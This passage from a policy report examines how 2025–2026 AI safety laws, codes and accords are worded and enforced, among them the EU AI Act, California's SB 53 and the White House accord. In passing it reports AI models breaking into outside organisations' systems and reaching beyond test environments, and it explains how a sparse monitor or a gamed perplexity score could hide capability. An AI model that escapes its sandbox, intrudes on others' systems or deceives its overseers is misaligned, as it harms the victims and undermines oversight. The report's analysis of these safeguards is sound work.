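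The AI Office sent formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

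The first difficult case then involved OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI research model had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name any company.

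Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 mentions risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The code is clearer. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. If the lawyers who rely on the exemption are right, this part of the code goes further than the law, and the two companies could have broken a promise to the EU without breaking any rule that the AI Office can enforce.

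### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) instead leaves each large developer to write its own safety rules and requires the developer to follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025)). It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

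The law defines its scope with numbers. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large developer is a company that trains such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This is much clearer than the "current industry frontier" of the White House commitments. A company can't easily dispute whether it is covered, although a calculation count is a crude measure of danger, since a model can take little computation to train and still be good at hacking.

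A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models (official digest, CalMatters). The framework explains how the developer identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and protect employees who report dangers.

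The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* also includes a duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Breaches can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million each (BillTrack50), which only the attorney general can seek. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework, and the publicity from a lawsuit might well do more damage.

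Suppose Larkfield is now large enough for SB 53 to apply, and its framework includes its old promise not to release a model that completes more than 20 of 200 hacking exercises. If it releases a model that completed 23, it has probably broken the law, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken a promise. If Larkfield had instead written that it would release models once risks were "sufficiently minimized", the wording in OpenAI's framework, the attorney general would have far more trouble proving a breach. Larkfield could also comply by raising its limit to 30 before the release, then publishing the change and a reason for it within 30 days.

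So SB 53 makes the existing promises enforceable but no stronger. It doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must stop. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance might or might not qualify.

Other flexible wording remains. Every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally (the law firm ZwillGen counts this among the law's main duties). The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban still matters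 because so many earlier promises rested on a company's word, and Larkfield can no longer simply claim to have run tests that it didn't run.

Companies can respond by keeping separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, so readers can't assume that California will enforce every promise in the latter.

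### New York and the prospect of pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Although "unreasonable" was open to interpretation, the ban would have restricted what companies could do, beyond requiring them to disclose information.

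Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. The amended act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

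Both laws could lose their force if Congress pre-empts them by passing a federal law that displaces state rules on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. By June 2026 SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI, one of the companies it regulates, had proposed pre-emption.

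### From a published framework to an enforceable one

The table follows the duty to have a safety framework from the Seoul commitments into the two later texts.

| Question | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, in force 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | each signatory | each signatory that provides a model with systemic risk | developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What do they do? | publish a framework | adopt, follow and update one | write, follow and publish one |
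| Which systems? | its frontier models | models with systemic risk | models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train |
| By when? | February 2025 | two weeks before release, then a yearly assessment | 1 January 2026, then a yearly review |
| What threshold? | the company's own | the company's own, but measurable | the company's own |
| What evidence? | the published framework | an unredacted copy for the AI Office, and a public summary if necessary | the published framework, with redactions |
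| Who judges? | nobody named | the AI Office | the attorney general and the courts |

The biggest change is in the last row, because two authorities can now ask whether a company follows its framework. The scope and dates are also much firmer. The threshold has changed least, although Seoul's critics considered it the most important part. Legislators may have had good reason to leave it alone, since there is no agreed way to measure these dangers. But as a result, a regulator can hold a company to its own limit but cannot say that the limit was too high.

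### From sharing information to reporting in five days

Incident reporting began with softer wording. The Hiroshima code of 2023 encouraged developers to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, among themselves and with governments and researchers, so a single conversation might count as compliance.

| Text | Which incidents? | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it? |
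|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | not defined | none | other developers, governments, researchers and others |
| EU AI Act | serious incidents | "without undue delay" | the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code | four groups of serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | the same |
| SB 53 | critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | the Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
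| RAISE Act | critical safety incidents | 72 hours | the state |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025)). The reports must set out the chain of events and the causes. Apart from an exception for "exceptional circumstances", a regulator could check most of these requirements by comparing dates.

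The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which seems to give companies a reason not to look. To counter this, signatories must monitor sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems. In California, the period starts when the company discovers the incident.

A short reporting deadline does little good if the definition of an incident leaves out the ones that matter. The EU code and California's SB 53 define incidents differently, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows. The EU code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI probably had five days to report it. SB 53 covers theft of model weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's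 controls in a way that materially increases that risk. Nobody is known to have died because of the breach, and it happened during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that SB 53 didn't require a report.

The public will learn little directly from either system. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The EU treats what it receives as confidential. Officials can now check whether a company reported on time, which nobody could do under the Hiroshima code, but journalists and researchers mostly can't.

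### What OpenAI asked Congress for

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. The company proposed that Congress adopt the main elements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, and then pre-empt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to conduct compulsory evaluations of the most capable models before their release.

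Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined what each clause of the blueprint would need to work. She wrote the paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and found that the blueprint's most important terms had no definitions. The blueprint doesn't say what makes a risk "severe", although "severe risk" determines what companies must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law protects and when a company is liable. It would have companies "implement appropriate safeguards" and explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed". OpenAI was offering these phrases as the basis for a statute, though they would fail the checklist in a voluntary code.

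The clause on incidents has the same problem. It would require companies to report "critical safety incidents involving deployed models", but it sets no deadline and names no recipient. Khan compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. Because the clause is limited to deployed models, it would not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face a month later.

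OpenAI was more exact about the limits on the evaluator. CAISI would "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations", but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this would weaken the requirement most when the agency was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's design avoids giving one official a veto over every new model, which she accepts as a legitimate aim. But it also removes the only point at which anyone outside the company could stop a release, and liability after a catastrophe wouldn't undo the harm.

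The audit plan specifies who would do what and how often. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. But the auditor would mainly check whether the company followed its own framework and controls, and Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist. Because the country has about five frontier developers, she thinks government inspectors might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry that the developers pay.

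Her greatest worry is that pre-emption could remove the state laws before their federal replacement works. Congress could pass pre-emption in a day, but the methods for measuring loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, may take years to work out. The phrase "the same frontier safety risks" would also need a careful definition, or companies and states would spend years in court over which laws had survived.

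In defence of OpenAI's blueprint, the company described its recommendations for CAISI as guiding principles and expected others to work out the details. Congress could also borrow definitions from the state laws, such as SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Khan counters that the laws and codes OpenAI wanted to build on don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would itself require a lot of drafting.

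But OpenAI could have used more precise wording. Khan lists what the blueprint's transparency reports would need: set contents, a schedule, a place to file them, an unredacted copy for a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over redactions. The EU code, which OpenAI had signed, includes the first four. A developer could also propose a stronger evaluator than the blueprint's. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

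## The accords and principles of 2026

On 2 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with the government. At the end of September, Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation, which the president still opposed, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. So the US government collected promises from named companies, as it had in 2023. Two further sets of principles and pledges came out of Britain that autumn.

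### A framework that the public can't read

The June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). National security agencies could get early access to the models that are best at hacking, but the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the order an important step but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

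The details are in a separate framework, which the administration has not published. On 9 September, a coalition of policy advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

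Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, gives officials access to a new model three days before release. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so three days might be enough, or the framework might also set a minimum that Larkfield has missed. The framework might cover only models above a certain level of hacking ability, and Larkfield's model might fall below it. Outsiders can't find out, and may not even know whether Larkfield agreed to take part. If Larkfield then announces that it "fully complies with the federal framework", they can't show that the claim is false.

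This is a different fault from vague wording. Even if the framework names an actor, a date and a threshold for every duty, and officials and companies can hold each other to it, the public can't check whether a company kept its promises without knowing what it promised.

There are reasons to keep part of such a framework secret, since publishing the exact hacking tests would help a developer train a model to pass them and might help criminals too. But that doesn't explain withholding the number of days, the kinds of model covered or the names of the companies taking part. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, anyone can read the duties but only officials see the unredacted reports, which shows that a government can publish the rules and still protect sensitive details.

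Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company that faces export controls may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether the government was following agreed steps in June or improvising.

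### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it ran to two pages, one of them for signatures, and Trump published it on his own social network. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

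The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

In one remark to reporters, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, called the accord "a statement of principles", "a statement of standards" and "commitments that are voluntary" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump compared it to a constitution (Singh (2026), in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*). Most of the accord consists of commitments in the sense used here, because it gives named companies things to do. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the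 wording, which sets out four "layers" of controls and audits.

| Layer | What each company undertakes | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking "in unintended ways" | how good "robust" controls have to be |
| Internal team | check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults | whether the team is independent of the staff it checks |
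| External auditor or evaluator | have an outsider assess whether the controls work | who counts as independent, and how often they assess |
| Board committee | oversee the other three layers, receive their reports and see that faults are fixed | how quickly the company has to fix them |

The accord is clear about who acts, since six people signed it for six companies. It is less clear about which systems it covers, because "frontier models" has meant something different in nearly every code since 2023. The September text had no dates.

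The first layer is ambiguous in a way that could matter a great deal. Companies are to have controls to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. On one reading, a company promises a result, and a single break-in would show that it had failed. That would be unusually easy to test, because the victim is an outsider and may well notice the break-in. On the other reading, the company promises only to have controls with that purpose, and a break-in would show only that its controls were inadequate on that occasion. A company in trouble would surely choose the second reading. Mascellino links the clause to disclosures from three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

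In the third layer, auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. Suppose Larkfield's only control is a program that checks one in every hundred of its model's conversations for signs of hacking. An honest auditor confirms that it does, and Larkfield passes, though its model could be breaking into computers in the other ninety-nine. It would be better to check whether the controls are enough for the model's abilities, but that requires a threshold, and the accord leaves each company to find its own.

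The evidence also stays inside the company. Under the accord, the layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditors' reports go to the board committee. Members of the public would have to trust the committee or hope that the company publishes something.

### Who would notice a breach?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and gave reporters a reason to expect companies to honour it: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." He added that they would be "policing each other".

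This is partly true. Rivals understand the technology better than most officials do, and they can gain customers by exposing a careless competitor. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have openly criticised other laboratories. But a rival has no more access to a company's research computers than a journalist does, and the accord doesn't entitle it to read anyone else's audit. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, and companies that work together in this way may prefer not to accuse one another in public, particularly when an accident at one of them could bring regulation for all six.

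The argument about companies being "at stake" depends on a company bearing the consequences of the harm its models do. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, disputes that it does. Duball quotes him as arguing that the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions, and that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk. But OpenAI faces a class action over the breach of Hugging Face, so the courts may yet make a developer pay for some of the harm.

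Duball also noted that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a company that advertised a safety promise and then ignored it. No one announced an enforcement mechanism for the accord.

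Other reactions depended on what people compared the accord with. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and said they were committed to them either way. That statement doesn't oblige anyone to support a bill, but it would be awkward for a company that later told Congress such audits were impossible.

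### The deadlines of 3 December

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force also told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning includes no deadline or penalty.

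On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for an accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, called the accord "nonbinding". The White House published the dates that evening in a post on X, and Stan set them out as five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
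| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety | whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor | whether the company or the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | whether the roadmap exists and has dates |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | little, unless the company publishes them |
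| 31 January 2027 | "aim to" have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | almost nothing |

The dates are a large improvement, because in October a company that had done nothing could say it was working on all four layers. On 1 January 2027 reporters can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline published by the White House. The roadmap is the easiest to check because it has to be announced. It may also be the most useful, since a roadmap with dates would give outsiders more to check.

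A developer can hire an auditor or form a team without leaving any public record. The team commitment is particularly easy to meet, because large developers already employ safety staff and could rename an existing group. In August, outsiders couldn't establish whether OpenAI's preparedness team still existed.

The answer to "Who acts?" has become slightly less clear since September. Reports of the signing listed xAI as Musk's company, while Stan's list for December has SpaceX. Musk runs both, but the auditor will have to know which company's board and models to examine.

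The last row, which covers the layer that oversees all the others, has the weakest wording. It is the only one whose deadline a company can miss without breaking its promise. If Larkfield promises to hold a board meeting by 31 January and holds none, it has broken its promise. If it promises only to *aim* to hold one, it can show that it sent an invitation and two directors declined. Proving a breach would then require evidence that Larkfield never meant to hold the meeting, which would be in its executives' minds or private emails. The reason for the softer verb may be innocent, since independent directors are busy and the holidays fall in the middle of the period. A later date with a firm verb would have solved that problem and kept the promise testable.

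Stan points out that the audit itself also has no deadline. Larkfield could sign a contract on 30 December 2026, agree on the scope during 2027 and receive its first report in 2029, by which time the models under review would be obsolete. One sentence would fill the gap by requiring the auditor to deliver its first report by a given date and the company to publish at least the conclusions within a given number of days.

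### What makes an auditor independent?

The commitment to hire an auditor depends on an undefined term. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too. The argument is partly self-interested, but legitimately so, because a credible market for audits protects both the public and the auditors who do proper work, who might otherwise be "undercut by those who don't".

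This undercutting can happen without anyone being corrupt. In an invented example, one firm charges Larkfield $2 million, sends ten engineers for four months and tries to get past the controls. Another charges $100,000 and spends two weeks reading documents that Larkfield has chosen. Both firms issue a letter stating that the controls operate as intended. If customers and officials can't tell the letters apart, Larkfield has little reason to pay for the more thorough review, and the careful firm either cuts its work or leaves the market.

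The accord has no rules on AI auditors' independence equivalent to those for financial auditors in the US. After accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred US audit firms from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit, required the lead audit partner to rotate off a client after five years, and created a board to inspect the auditors. An investor who reads that an "independent" auditor has approved a company's accounts can therefore look up what "independent" means.

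Several relationships would cast doubt on an auditor's independence under any sensible definition. The auditor might sell other services to the company, have helped design the controls it now inspects, or depend on the company for most of its income. A university laboratory that takes no fee could still rely on the company for free access to its models, which it might lose after a harsh report. Even the six signatories have ties to one another, because Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and Google sells them computing power. An evaluator from one of the other five would therefore be external to the company but hardly independent of it.

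The phrase "auditor or evaluator" in the September text also gives companies a choice. An auditor in the usual sense checks whether an organisation follows its procedures, while an evaluator such as METR tests what the model can do. A company that follows its procedures but has a dangerous model could choose an auditor and avoid a bad result from an evaluator. The December commitment mentions only an auditor, so there is even less reason to expect tests of the models themselves.

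Strict independence rules would reduce the number of eligible auditors. Khan, who studied OpenAI's legislative blueprint, doubted that there were enough qualified auditors for even a handful of developers. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a definition of independence that excluded all of them might leave nobody competent to hire by the end of December. An easier first step would be to require companies to disclose the auditor's name, the fee, any other business between the two and the access granted, so that readers could judge the auditor's independence for themselves.

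### Principles from Dumfries House

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence appeared the day after those deadlines and have a quite different purpose. King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of public affairs, ran further confidential talks. The foundation announced the principles on 4 December, with a reception at Buckingham Palace.

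As Ditchley summarises them, the principles present AI as an engine of human progress that should serve people and the environment. They call for "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability, and cover opportunities in work and education and the fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Apart from the mention of the frontier, these themes could have appeared in a set of AI principles from 2019.

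Those themes don't answer most of the questions on the checklist. "Prudence at the frontier" doesn't identify who has to be prudent or what a prudent company does differently from a reckless one. It also sets no date or threshold, and doesn't specify what evidence would show compliance or who would judge it.

Ditchley didn't set out to write commitments, though, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure. Its stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame human values and limits against which people might judge their choices. A text like that succeeds if it changes the questions a board asks before approving a product, and an outsider could hardly detect that change.

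Some reports have described technology companies as signatories to the principles, but Ditchley's announcement refers only to "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other organisations, who contributed to the work. Unlike signatories, who have accepted the text and can be criticised for ignoring it, participants may have argued against half of it. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said in the announcement that "we welcome" the principles, which stops short of adopting them. If Larkfield sent someone to Dumfries House and later cut its safety staff, critics could call it hypocritical but couldn't point to a promise it had broken.

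The most practical sentences in the announcement come from John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering. He said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into responsible practice. They would need to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. They would also need to test, verify and monitor systems as they change, and be equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. Lazar at least identifies kinds of action, but someone would still have to add dates and thresholds.

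### Pledges to the Information Commissioner

In October 2026, ten AI developers made pledges to the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. Unlike the White House accord, these pledges are based on existing law, which the companies would still have to obey if they withdrew.

UK data protection law also uses flexible terms, such as its requirement that organisations take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect personal data. But the commissioner can investigate, decide what was appropriate in a particular case and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that makes a vague promise to the commissioner therefore can't decide alone what the promise means, at least where it overlaps with a legal duty.

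The same overlap limits what a pledge can add. If Larkfield pledges to "respect people's data rights", it has only promised to obey the law, and nobody is better protected than before. If it pledges to answer every request to delete personal data within ten days, it has set itself a stricter limit than the statute's usual one month. Each of the ten developers' pledges therefore needs to be compared with existing law to see whether it goes beyond a legal duty or restates it. A restatement may even do slight harm if people come to see a legal obligation as a favour from the company.

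### A limit that can be measured

None of these texts sets a numerical limit on how capable an AI system may become. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

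Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Models really work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) For a passage of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no model may go below unless its developer shows its safeguards.

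A numerical limit has clear advantages over a vague term like "robust". Two laboratories that run the same test on the same text can compare their results directly, and a score of 1.9 is below a limit of 2. The result also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous a model seems.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning.

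The first objection is that perplexity measures only how well a model learned to predict text, which is the first stage of its training. Developers then train it further by trial and reward, give it tools, and let it work on a problem for hours. Larkfield could take two copies of a model with a perplexity of 3, leave the first unchanged, and train the second to find and exploit security flaws. A test of the original model would give both copies the same score, even though only the second can break into a bank's computer systems.

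Gaming the measure would be easy. Suppose Larkfield's model chooses among 100,000 words and gives each correct word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Larkfield then averages every prediction with an even spread across all 100,000 words. The probability of each correct word falls to just over 1/4, and the perplexity rises to almost 4. But the most likely word stays the same, because every word's probability is halved and then raised by the same tiny amount, so anyone who always takes the top choice gets the same text. An inspector with access to the model could catch this, but someone who saw only the published score could not.

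If the test text is public, a developer can train on it and get a misleadingly good score, or avoid similar material and get a misleadingly bad one, but outsiders can't repeat the test if the text is secret. An independent body could hold the text and run the test itself, though this again raises the question of who counts as independent.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning applies even if every company obeyed the limit honestly. A laboratory whose model had reached the permitted perplexity would stop improving its text prediction and put its computing power into this trial-and-reward training, which barely affects the score. Models could keep becoming more capable while staying within the agreement. The limit would then pass all seven questions on the checklist without restraining the growth in capability that worried people.

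A defender of the proposal could answer that perplexity needn't catch everything. California's law on frontier AI already uses a count of calculations, also a crude measure, to decide which models it covers. A rough trigger can be worth having if it is hard to dispute and is used alongside other tests, such as tests of hacking or automated research. Altman and Brockman proposed only that a laboratory should have to show adequate safeguards before going further, not that a low score should end development. The score would determine when a company has to make its case, but somebody would still have to decide what "adequate" means.

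## Does vague wording help or hinder binding rules?

Words such as "appropriate" are common in voluntary AI codes and have since appeared in the EU's code of practice and OpenAI's proposal for a federal statute. Some scholars regard loosely worded texts as a useful early stage on the way to law, while critics of corporate ethics codes think such texts delay or weaken it. Each side relies on several linked claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

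### The case for starting vague

Parties who can't agree on an exact duty can often agree on a broad one. Abbott and Snidal count vague agreements as well as non-binding ones as soft law, and argue that governments often choose soft law deliberately. It is easier to agree on, takes less control away from each government and leaves room for compromise. It also lets the parties learn about a problem before they commit to one solution.

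Suppose a government asks three AI companies to test their models for hacking ability. One would agree to run 200 exercises, another would agree to 50, and the third won't commit to a number. All three could sign a promise of "appropriate testing" right away, and the government could tighten the wording later.

Governments agreed on a vague treaty to protect the ozone layer before they agreed on a precise one. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 obliged them to take "appropriate measures" but set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed them to halving their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the 1990s. The convention gave them a place to negotiate those limits. But scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and that discovery may have done more than the convention to bring the limits about.

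Signing a vague text doesn't settle the original dispute, though. The company that refused a number can refuse it again later, and in the meantime it appears to have agreed. Abbott and Snidal give good reasons for soft law, but only some of them are reasons for vague words like "appropriate". A government that wants a flexible agreement can leave it non-binding and still include the number. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, might accept a target of 200 exercises if missing it brought embarrassment but no fine.

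The case for vagueness also rests on the speed of the technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, makes this point in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). The "pacing problem" is that a technology can affect society faster than legislatures can respond. Marchant recalls discussions about nanotechnology in which some participants insisted that only hard law would be enough. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. Soft law is quicker to write and easier to abandon if it fails, and it can apply across borders. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls it a "second-best approach" that fills the gap until hard law is in place.

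Rapid change is a reason to make a text easy to amend, which isn't quite the same as leaving it vague. A company can update exact wording quickly if it wants to, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in 2026. Broad wording works better where nobody will be around to update the text, or where changing a number would mean reopening a difficult negotiation.

### When a broad standard costs less than an exact rule

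Lawyers have long debated a version of this question, as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as "no faster than 55 miles per hour", sets what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard, such as "no faster than is reasonable", leaves a judge to decide that afterwards. Kaplow (1992) compared the two in *Rules versus Standards*. Rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right limit in advance. Standards usually take more effort to use, because each person has to predict what a court will think, and the court then has to decide.

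In a simplified form of the comparison, let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them to one case. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases, n, is large enough:

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

As an invented example, suppose that researching a sensible limit on hacking ability costs $5 million, while drafting the phrase "adequate safeguards" costs $500,000. Checking one model against the limit costs $10,000, while arguing over whether its safeguards are adequate costs $100,000. The limit costs $4.5 million more to develop but saves $90,000 per model, so it becomes cheaper overall after 50 models, which takes two years if five developers each release five models a year.

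Now suppose AI improves so fast that the limit is useless after one year. The drafters would have to pay for new research after only 25 models, so the standard would be cheaper. This pacing problem is a legitimate reason for a legislature to write "adequate" into a statute about AI.

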